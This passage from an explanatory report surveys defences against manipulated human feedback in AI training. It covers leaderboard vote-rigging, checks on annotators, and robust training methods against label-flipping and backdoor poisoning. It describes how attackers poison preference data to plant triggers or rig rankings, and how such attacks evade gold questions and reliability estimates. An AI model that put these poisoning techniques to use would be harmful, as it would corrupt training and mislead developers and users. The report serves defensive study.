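where an action is a prompt or a vote. Without any defences, one free account is enough to send the 45,000 prompts that move a model from second place to first, and the attacker pays only the $440 for the classifier.

A rate limit of 100 prompts per account would force the same attacker to get 450 accounts. It wouldn't reduce privacy if the site already has accounts, but it would also stop the most active honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit at the median user's number of prompts, which would restrict about half of all users. Arena tells users that they may vote as often as they like, although it had some form of rate limiting by early 2025. A site could also ignore repeated prompts. The attacker would then have to train the classifier on a new prompt each time,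 at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for the whole attack. This would affect honest users little, except that questions many people ask would count for less.

Rate limits do little if accounts are free, so sites may require users to log in with an email address, phone number or social media profile. The site can then build an account history and look for unusual voting, but logging in also links people's prompts to their identities. Some users will stop voting, and others may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would make the votes less representative. Checking histories also puts new users at a disadvantage if the site trusts them less. An attacker can vote normally some of the time to avoid detection. In tests by Min and colleagues, casting about 20% normal votes reduced the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain in rank by less than 15%. Verified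 accounts are also for sale, as AlgorithmWatch found with data suppliers.

Huang and colleagues found that a site could publish slightly wrong scores to catch attackers who copy the public ranking, because the attackers' votes would match the wrong scores. This would also make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.

Proof of interaction would help most in registries such as ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or a confirmed task, or at least that the registry count ratings with and without evidence separately. Linking ratings to payments on a public blockchain would let anyone see which agents a reviewer had paid. If only payments counted as proof, people who used a free service would be excluded. An owner could also still pay their own agent from a second account and get most of the money back. The researchers therefore also suggest, but have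 not tested, a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, and a limit on the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source. A deposit would discourage honest reviewers who are short of money or afraid of a dispute.

Requiring proof of interaction adds no protection for votes on a chatbot's answers, because the attacker in the experiments by Hilel and colleagues actually has the conversations. A developer could discard votes where the user's prompt supplied the answer, but people also supply text for good reasons, such as asking a model to correct a paragraph.

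Delaying the use of votes gives a developer time to notice that many accounts have suddenly started voting on the same subject. Arena's preliminary scores are the nearest existing example, though Arena publishes the score while it waits for new votes. None of these studies measured how much a delay would help in training. A delay would require no extra work from users, but the developer would have to store their conversations for longer. If it waited too long, the votes would be about a model it no longer used.

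## Checking contributors and their labels before training

A website that collects votes from strangers can do little more than make cheating harder. Data suppliers have more control over their paid contributors, because they can test people before hiring them, give several people the same task, and stop using anyone whose work looks bad.

### Tests before the work begins

Most contributors have to pass tests before they are given a paid task. In *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), a screenwriter describes filling out ten applications and doing 20 unpaid hours of tests before getting a first contract. Such tests show what people can do when they are trying to get hired. They are less useful for predicting how the same people will work late at night three months later, and they don't assess anyone who buys a contributor's account. AlgorithmWatch has documented a trade in these accounts.

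Some researchers want suppliers to select people for general reasoning ability. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues gave ten people with university degrees a 20-item rationality test. They then judged whether GPT-4 had answered multiple-choice questions correctly, and later judged the same answers again. High scorers repeated their verdicts 92% of the time and differed from the expert labels on 8% of questions. Low scorers repeated theirs 45% of the time and differed on 34%.

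The gap is large, but it is weak evidence for choosing annotators this way. With ten participants, one or two people could account for much of it, and a single PhD student wrote all the expert labels. The questions were rationality puzzles, so the study mainly shows that people who are good at such puzzles can check answers to them. The researchers did not ask participants which of two acceptable answers they preferred, or train a model on the verdicts. The 45% figure is also strange, since someone who flipped a coin for each verdict would repeat their earlier verdict about half the time.

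A trial on the real task is more informative. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues started with a training phase where 9.4% of tasks were attention tests. A queue of work could move to the main collection only after annotators passed at least 85% of its tests. The team and its supplier also removed more than 350 people who failed several checks, compared with the 3,603 people in the finished dataset.

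### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that a supplier mixes into ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good gold question needs two properties. Its answer must be certain, because if careful people would split evenly on it, you can't tell from a wrong answer whether someone made an effort. It must also look like any other task, or people will answer the gold questions carefully and hurry through the other tasks.

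Researchers found candidates by selecting the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of six public datasets, the model agreed with the human choice more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest. Human experts can then remove the remaining doubtful cases.

The researchers tried this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. They compared gold questions with cruder checks that tell people to "select the first option". For each kind of check, they measured the gap in accuracy on the ordinary tasks between people who passed every check and people who failed at least one. The gap was larger for the gold questions, probably because plain instructions catch only people who don't read at all.

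If a model is used to choose the gold questions, anyone who pastes the tasks into a chatbot will probably pass. If the reward model favours long answers, the answer key may favour them too.

Even so, gold questions are very good at catching people who don't try. If the pass mark is 43 out of 50, someone who clicks at random on every task has about one chance in ten million of passing, but someone who does so on only three tasks in ten, and gets the rest right, passes about half the time.

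People may also adjust their effort to the test. If there is a bonus for passing, an annotator has a reason to work just hard enough to get it. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes additional gold questions much less useful than ordinary statistics would suggest. With n gold questions, the developer's loss from not being able to see effort directly shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 / √(n × ln n)

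Going from 25 gold questions (ones with known answers) to 100 cuts the loss by a little more than half. If effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging someone would fall exponentially as questions were added. The paper recommends a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, and warns that too few make the system easier to attack. For example, an attacker with several accounts could identify the gold questions by looking for tasks that keep coming up.

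Random gold questions offer almost no protection against someone who lies about one subject. Suppose an attacker reverses every comparison about refunds to gift cards, which make up 1% of the tasks, and does everything else carefully. The chance that 50 randomly chosen gold questions include none on that subject is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

Even if one of the 50 test questions is about gift cards, an attacker who lies only on that subject scores 49 and passes easily. The supplier would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of including one about gift cards. It could write extra questions on subjects where lies would do the most harm, such as payments or drug doses. But to catch a backdoor this way, it would have to guess the trigger.

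### Several people, one task

Labels can be checked without a known answer by giving the same task to several people. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five annotators, it is right 94% of the time, but the labels cost five times as much as one annotator's.

Repeated labels also show how much people agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because people agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

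kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators check 100 trajectories for leaks of customer data. Each flags ten, and both flag the same trajectory in five cases. They also agree on the 85 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had flagged half of the trajectories, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

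Kappa compares two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, copes with missing labels, and can count the difference between a 1 and a 5 as worse than the difference between a 4 and a 5:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A low value may mean that the annotators are careless, the instructions are vague, or people want different things, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which. Annotators who share a bias can also reach a high value with wrong labels.

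Written reasons can help to tell these cases apart, and Zhang and colleagues asked annotators for a reason with 28% of their annotations. But reasons help only if annotators write their own. On Fowler's first project, managers told annotators to copy their justifications word for word from the scoring guidelines, which would make a thoughtful score and a random one look alike.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

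Majority voting counts everyone equally, which wastes information when some annotators are much better than others. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time says A, and two who are right 60% of the time say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the comparison is between

A is right: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

B is right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of A is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although A lost the vote.

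The developer usually doesn't know these accuracies. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them together with the true answers, originally for working out patients' true responses from conflicting records. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos, describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely answer to each task from all the labels.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each annotator's error rate.
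3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can detect when a contributor identifies safe outputs reliably but misses half of the unsafe ones.

It may seem odd that accuracy can come out of labels alone. The information is in how often people agree. If two annotators have accuracies a and b on a question with two options, and their mistakes are independent, then

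2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The annotator who is right 90% of the time will agree with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two will agree with each other 52% of the time. If all three annotators do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit these agreement rates are 90%, 60% and 60%.

The calculation fails badly when mistakes are not independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independence, given the true answer, as the model's key assumption. Suppose the two weaker annotators use the same chatbot and always give the same answer, but still agree with the careful annotator 58% of the time. The best-fitting accuracy estimates are then 100% for the pair and 58% for the careful annotator. One team working through several accounts could cause the same error.

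The method also assumes that each task has one right answer. It suits questions such as whether the agent looked up the order before paying. But if the question is how carefully an agent should check a form, the method would rate people with complicated paperwork as unreliable because they are in the minority.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which allows for some tasks being harder than others:

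P(correct) = sigmoid(annotator's ability × easiness of the task)

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a task with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. A mistake on a very hard task therefore lowers the annotator's estimated ability only a little. Developers can also combine the method with gold questions. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labeled video clips, fixed the answers to a trusted set of tasks and used people's errors on that set as the starting point for its estimates. This should make it harder for a mistaken majority to determine the final labels.

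Such a method easily handles crude sabotage. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time, because the method counts each of their votes as evidence for the other answer. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes deliberately chose the worst output, and otherwise paid no attention and chose at random. This anonymous account is a rare admission of sabotage by a paid contributor. The contractor suspected that it made little difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

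A careful attacker benefits from the same weighting. Someone who lies only about gift cards earns a high reliability score by labeling everything else honestly, and the method then gives their false labels more weight than an ordinary annotator's honest ones.

### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the answer

Gold questions reward effort only where someone already knows the answer. Peer prediction is meant to reward honest work without an answer key by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Paying for agreement alone would not reward honesty, because someone who expects most people to prefer the friendlier reply would choose it even after noticing that it was wrong.

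The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. People earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / typical predicted share)

Suppose 40% of annotators prefer a cautious reply and 60% a quick one, but the typical prediction was 25% and 75%. Choosing the cautious reply scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and choosing the quick one scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority scores higher because its choice was more common than predicted. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

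Participants expect an honest answer to earn the most because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who likes the cautious reply, for example, will think it is more popular than other people realise. The argument requires many participants who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and expect one another to be honest. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to AI models, calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool can make up for their absence.

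In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for preference comparisons that needs only one comparison from each person. In essence, if you prefer A to B, you gain when a second person prefers A to a third output, C, and lose when a third person prefers B to C. The design assumes that preferences are consistent enough for A's advantage over B to show up when each is compared with C.

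Rankings allow a simpler rule. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each contributor's pay depends on how many pairs of outputs they put in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. If you rank three outputs A, B, C and your peer ranks them A, C, B, you agree on two of the three pairs. Agreement is safe to reward here because the paper assumes that no output has an advantage before anyone reads it and that, after reading, your peer is more likely to share your order for each pair than to reverse it.

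Visible length could break the first assumption. If everyone knows that most people choose longer answers, the rule pays them to do the same. Contributors could also collude by ranking outputs in the order they appear on the screen, and they would then agree perfectly without reading anything. The paper's proof that honesty is the most profitable arrangement assumes that contributors don't coordinate in this way. A supplier can shuffle the order for each person, but that won't stop people from agreeing to put the longest answer first.

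Whether a scoring scheme rewards honesty also depends on how suppliers use the scores. Most of the theory concerns a person's average score, but suppliers often pay a bonus above a threshold or dismiss people below one. Contributors then care about their chance of clearing the threshold, and a lie might improve it. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), no earlier scheme reliably rewarded honesty under all such payment rules without strong assumptions. The paper introduces one that does for questions with two possible answers, and the ranking rule also does if its own assumptions hold.

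*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) cites two experiments with real participants that had contrasting results. In *Validating Bayesian Truth Serum in Large-Scale Online Human Experiments* (2017), Bayesian Truth Serum made answers more honest in surveys where the researchers knew how honest answers should be distributed. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), people playing a repeated online game under a peer prediction scheme learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most people on a flat payment told the truth. Chen and colleagues tested the ranking rule on simulated data and an existing dataset of sushi preferences, so it still needs a trial with paid annotators. No payment rule of this kind would deter an attacker who cares more about the agent's behaviour than about the bonus.

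### Reviewers and AI detection

Suppliers also have people review finished work. On one of Fowler's video-description projects, reviewers scored annotators from 1 to 5, and most people scored around 2. The corrections included replacing "red" with "maroon", and the criteria seemed to keep changing. Managers recruited reviewers from the highest-scoring annotators, so reviewers had probably absorbed whatever habits earned those scores.

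Outside experts are more independent, but having them check every label would cost too much. Reviewers in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors. Suppose an expert recognises lies at the same rate and checks a random 5% of a contributor's 1,000 labels. If ten of those 1,000 labels are lies, the expert has only about a 20% chance of catching any of them.

Much of the reviewing effort now goes into finding AI-written work. Cox obtained internal documents from OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. The documents bar reviewers from using GPTZero or any other detector to enforce the ban on AI, because "They are not reliable," although Scale AI had recommended a similar detector to its supervisors a few years earlier. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously quick work, and judge the overall pattern. Some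 contractors have lost their jobs as a result, including one who admitted to Cox that the accusation was true. Mercor, which hired two of the people Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

Academic researchers have the same difficulty. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of these had noticed AI-written answers. Their most common clues were writing style and unusual speed, and only five had used automatic detectors. Seventeen rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones, so some of the blocked workers may have been honest. Nine of the survey's respondents admitted using AI to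 fill in parts of it.

There appears to be no published estimate of how often data suppliers accuse honest contributors. Small error rates add up, as Davalos and Yin (2024) pointed out about schools in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts at random, a contributor who submits 100 honest texts has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A supplier that banned people after a single flag would lose most of the honest contributors who submitted at least that many texts. In practice, the errors probably cluster on people who write like a chatbot, so most honest contributors avoid being flagged, but the others are flagged repeatedly, which looks like proof that they used one.

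A model can screen both prose and labels. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes adding a model's predictions to the Dawid–Skene method as though the model were one more annotator. This should help find slips on easy tasks. But if a pharmacist corrects a mistake that the screening model also makes, the pharmacist's label will look like the error. Sending such labels to a second pharmacist is safer than deleting them, because the developer is paying for these corrections.

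### Appeals

Because these checks are sometimes wrong, contributors need a way to contest the results. But the OpenAI project documents tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since people who know the signs of cheating can hide them. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves an honest contributor who is wrongly suspected with no specific claim to answer.

Evidence of honest work doesn't always help. Gizmodo reported in 2024 on a freelance writer whose client received a 95% "AI" score for an article. The writer sent a timestamped record of the drafting but still lost the job, which provided 90% of his income. In *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026), an anonymous and unconfirmed Glassdoor review, an Outlier contributor describes losing an account soon after scoring 5 out of 5 in a quality check. The listed violations included lip-syncing,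 although the job was editing text.

Monitoring could provide better evidence, such as a recording of someone writing an answer, but it also raises privacy concerns. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier's tracking and identity checks. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not ruled on the complaints.

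A supplier could hear appeals without revealing its methods. It could give the disputed work to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict, or ask the contributor to do a similar task on a video call. If it also reviewed a random sample of bans this way, whether or not the contributors had appealed, it would learn roughly how often each check leads it to ban honest people, and could stop using the checks that do so most often.

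### Which failures each check catches

| Check | Carelessness | Incompetence | Shared bias | Targeted deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification tests | Rarely, as applicants try hard | Yes, if the test resembles the job | No | No |
| Gold questions | Yes | Yes, where answers are certain | Only with questions designed for it | Rarely |
| Repeated labels and Dawid–Skene | Yes | Yes, if mistakes are independent | No | Only if honest people label the same subject |
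| Peer prediction | In theory | Only by encouraging effort | No | No |
| Expert review | Yes, in the work sampled | Yes | If the experts don't share the bias | Rarely |
| AI detection and screening | Partly | Partly | No | No |

To detect whether contributors share a preference for longer answers, experts can write gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly wrong. Contributors who use length as a shortcut will get these wrong, while those who merely like detail will get them right.

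Checking annotators' disagreement rates subject by subject can help reveal targeted deceit. Suppose honest annotators differ from the majority 30% of the time, and one person differs on 18 of 20 comparisons about gift cards. This would happen by chance less than once in ten million times, yet across 2,000 labels it raises the person's overall disagreement rate only from 30% to 30.6%. The person may still be an expert who is right about gift cards, so someone has to read the labels before acting on them.

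This works only if other people label the same comparisons. In the backdoor experiment by Rando and Tramèr, the attacker wrote the prompts containing the trigger and also judged the answers. A developer can prevent this by not letting people label answers to their own prompts. An attacker would then need an accomplice or several accounts.

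## Training methods that limit the influence of bad labels

Some bad labels will pass every check, especially those from someone who lies about one subject and is honest about everything else. Developers can limit the damage with training methods that give wrong labels less influence. Which methods work depends on whether the errors are accidental or chosen by an attacker.

### Correcting for random flips

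Suppose 70% of annotators prefer trajectory A to trajectory B, but one label in five comes out reversed by accident. A then wins only 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A developer that knows the flip rate, e, can work backwards:

true share = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here that gives (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6, which is 70% again.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this correction into preference training. If L(a,b) is the ordinary loss for a record that a beat b, the corrected loss is

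((1 − e) × L(a,b) − e × L(b,a)) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a is better, and the model currently gives it a 75% chance of winning, so that L(a,b) is 0.29 and L(b,a) is 1.39. If e is 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.08 for a correct label and 1.75 for a flipped one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.08) + 0.2 × 1.75, or 0.29, the same as with clean labels. The two averages are equal at any flip rate below one half.

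The correction makes each label noisier, so it needs more labels, by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. That factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. A flipped label also pushes the model further in the wrong direction than it would in ordinary DPO. The method works only because correct labels also push harder and outnumber the flipped ones. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a task about writing positive film reviews, the corrected method earned an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO earned 0.88. The researchers knew the flip rate because they had set it, but a developer would have to estimate it.

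### When an attacker chooses the flips

The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 comparisons about refunds to gift cards favour checking the order first, and an attacker flips 60 of those 90. Only 30 now favour checking, and ordinary training learns a gap of ln(30/70), or −0.85. A developer that corrects for a flip rate of 20% estimates the true share as (0.3 − 0.2)/0.6, or 17%, which gives a gap of −1.61, almost twice as large in the attacker's favour.

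In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence that does not try to identify the flipped labels. It relies on their earlier finding that, in a simplified type of model, flipping a given label shifts training by a fixed amount, which depends on how much the two answers differ and is the same whichever one is recorded as preferred. The developer can therefore rank all the comparisons by how much damage a flip could do, even if an attacker has already flipped some of the labels.

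The developer then chooses K, the largest number of flips it wants to withstand. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons that could do the most damage. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Either method can include an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If there are N comparisons and no more than K flips, the error in each training step is at most

error from deleting good data + K × d / (N − K)

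where d is the potential damage of the most dangerous comparison left. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and 100 flips. A flip could do 1.5 units of damage in each of the 100 most dangerous comparisons and 0.5 in each of the others. Without a defence, the attacker can cause an error of up to 100 × 1.5/1,000 = 0.15. After trimming, the attack can cause at most 100 × 0.5/900, or about 0.06.

Deleting good data could do more harm than trimming prevents. The paper's formula limits that harm to 0.20 here, so the guaranteed total is worse than with no defence. This is true for any numbers, because the formula's limit on the harm from deletion is always at least as large as the most harm an attacker could do to ordinary DPO. Trimming helps only when the deleted comparisons carried little information that the others lack, and the guarantee does not show that they did.

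The guarantee also becomes weak for rare subjects, where a few flipped labels have the most effect. To turn the error in each step into a limit on how far the final model can move, the proof divides by a number that is small when the data barely covers some kind of difference between answers.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. They trained a simple scorer on fixed text features instead of a whole language model, and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows how far each result was from a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, with 0 meaning identical.

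| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Most damaging comparisons flipped | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with the extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

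The noise-corrected loss was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against the targeted attack. Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it deletes, but in the targeted attack it deleted only 42% of the flipped comparisons and did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement in the last row came from the penalty. An older method, designed for data from a population that differs from the agent's users, did slightly better against this attack, at 0.103.

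The zeros in the first column are for the case where the developer knew there were no flips. When the developer prepared for 48,000 flips and there were none, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007.

These defences are less useful against smaller attacks. On three datasets of 6,000 comparisons, flipping 5% of the labels shifted the results of ordinary DPO by 0.010 to 0.015. The results of the versions with the extra penalty shifted at least twice as far, because the penalty did more harm than the attack. When the attacker flipped 10%, the versions with the penalty did very slightly better than ordinary DPO on one dataset and worse on the other two. They did better on all three only when 20% or more of the labels were flipped, and few attackers could control that much of a large dataset. None of the attacks used a trigger, and this measure would barely detect a backdoor because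 it uses ordinary prompts.

Earlier work dealt with broader kinds of tampering, but its guarantees are loose. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes an attacker can change a fraction ε of the data arbitrarily, including the trajectories. If the data covers all behaviour evenly, the upper bound on the loss grows almost in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage, the bound grows with ε^(1/4), so cutting the corrupted share to a hundredth lowers the bound only to about a third. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents acting together. Its bound grows with the square root of ε when coverage is limited.

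### Medians and the incentive to lie

If several people score the same output, the developer can use the median (the middle score) instead of the mean. Suppose five people give an output 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, and an attacker takes over one account and changes an 8 to 0. The mean falls from 7.6 to 6.0, but the median falls only from 8 to 7. With five scores, at least three must be false to move the median outside the range of the honest ones.

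The median also removes a reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks the output deserves a 7 can drag the mean down by reporting 0. If the median is 8, reporting 0 has the same effect as reporting 7.

Under other rules, well-meaning annotators can gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. In the example of the agent that fills in forms, submitting at once wins 60% of its comparisons, and confirming a summary wins 50%. The minority most prefers going through every field. If its members pretend to prefer the summary, the summary wins 70% and comes first. Their satisfaction rises from 0 to 8 out of 10, and the average across everybody rises from 6.0 to 8.6, but people with worse aims could use the same tactic.

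A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that two existing methods for combining people's preferences are not strategyproof. With one, a single person could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that person, cares about.

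They also proved that strict strategyproofness can greatly reduce how well an agent satisfies its contributors. In the worst case, with k contributors, the agent provides only 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two options fixed in advance, so it can fail to select the option that nearly everyone wants.

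One compromise is to let contributors gain only slightly by lying. The method fits a separate reward model to each contributor and takes the median of those models feature by feature. To allow for uncertainty, it plans for the least favourable values consistent with the data. The possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(features / comparisons per person). With 4,000 features and 1,500 comparisons per person, that is about 1.6, too large to guarantee much. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 400,000 comparisons per person.

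The method also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature of the agent's behaviour independently. Speed and thoroughness, for example, usually can't be adjusted independently, since more checking takes more time. The paper proves its results but does not test the method on real labels.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that are fully strategyproof, meaning no contributor can gain by lying, when the model chooses between two answers. One is a vote on each request, and another is random dictatorship, in which the model answers each request as a randomly chosen contributor would. Lying can't help under random dictatorship because a contributor's report matters only when it decides the answer. An attacker with 1% of the weight controls 1% of the answers.

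That limit would be acceptable for matters of tone, but an agent that paid one refund in a hundred without checking would still lose money. A majority vote would give that attacker no influence unless the vote was close, but it would overrule the same minority every time. Random dictatorship also misses compromises. In the form example, the agent would submit the form immediately 60% of the time and go through every field 40% of the time. Average satisfaction would be about 7.1, compared with 8.6 if it always asked for confirmation.

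In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable satisfaction when a few people care intensely about something and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

Developers could also use payments to discourage lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions rules adapted from auctions, which typically charge people for the losses their reports cause others. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and an attacker might be willing to pay.

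### Limiting one contributor's influence

Capping the number of labels each person can supply is much simpler. Suppose a subject has 300 honest comparisons, 270 of them in favour of checking the order, and one attacker adds 200 against. The gap falls from ln(270/30), or 2.20, to ln(270/230), or 0.16. If no contributor may supply more than ten labels on the subject, the gap falls only to ln(270/40), or 1.91.

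A cap on each contributor's labels has to apply within each subject as well as across the whole dataset, since an attacker with a tiny share of all the labels could supply most of the labels on one subject, such as gift cards. The cap does nothing against someone with 20 accounts who supplies ten labels from each. It also discards most of the work of an honest specialist who judged 200 cases that nobody else was qualified to judge.

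Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this made it harder for a model to exploit mistakes in any one reward model, even when 25% or 35% of the labels were wrong. The reward models were very small, and the wrong labels were random errors rather than a deliberate attack. Reward models trained on the same poisoned comparisons will probably all learn the same planted preference.

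A developer could limit the influence of any one contributor by dividing the contributors among, say, five reward models and using the median score. An attacker with one account could then corrupt only one model. If the attacker's prompts contained a secret trigger, the other four models would not have been trained on it and would probably score those prompts normally. However, each model would learn from only a fifth of the data, which could leave too few comparisons on rare subjects.

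### Testing the trained model

Developers can also look for planted behaviour after training, but ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.3%, but this limit doesn't apply to prompts containing a phrase that the testers never tried. A clean result partway through training is also weak evidence of safety, because Sanderson and colleagues found that a backdoor could seem to disappear and then return with a little more poisoned data.

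A more direct test is to train the model with and without one contributor's data and compare the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this comparison to measure how each person's participation affects everyone else. The estimates need a lot of data. Estimates from two random halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.39 for chatbot answers, with about 57 comparisons per person, and 0.90 for kidney allocation, with about 480 per person.

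To look for a backdoor, the developer should compare a model trained with the contributor's data and one trained without it on the contributor's own prompts. If the contributor planted a trigger in those prompts, the test will include it, so nobody has to guess what it is. Retraining a large model for each of thousands of contributors would cost too much, so developers would have to use small models, or leave out whole groups of contributors and then narrow the search.

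### Rewards without labels

When fixed rules supply the scores, there are no preference labels to corrupt. For this reason, Sanderson and colleagues call group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at each task and learns from how their scores compare. They note one exception from earlier work, in which untrusted computers generated the attempts and could poison training through them.

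Rule-based scoring blocks one important way for bad labels to influence training, because nobody can change a calculated score by choosing the wrong answer. GRPO doesn't provide this protection by itself, because developers can use it with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and bad labels then affect training again. Rule-based scores also don't remove a backdoor that entered earlier through the demonstrations.

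People still write the tests, rubrics and simulated workplaces. Suppose a simulated shop rewards an agent when the right customers get refunds. If half of the complaints are false, an agent that refunds everyone is right 50% of the time, and an agent that checks every order can be right every time. If the author includes only genuine complaints, both agents get full marks, and training doesn't reward checking. This can happen even if the scoring program has no errors, because the author left out the false complaints.

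Reviewing one scoring program and its test cases is much easier than reviewing 100,000 labels, and the developer can rerun the program after every change. But a mistake in the program affects every attempt at the task, so two people should write the test cases independently, and a third should try to earn a high score by doing the task badly.

### When the unusual answer is right

Suppose five people rate an answer that allows a patient on warfarin to take a little ibuprofen, and their scores are 8, 8, 8, 0 and 0. The median is 8, so the two zeros do not lower the result. That is useful if the zeros come from attackers, but if they come from the only two pharmacists in the group, dangerous advice gets a high score. No formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases, because the scores are the same in both.

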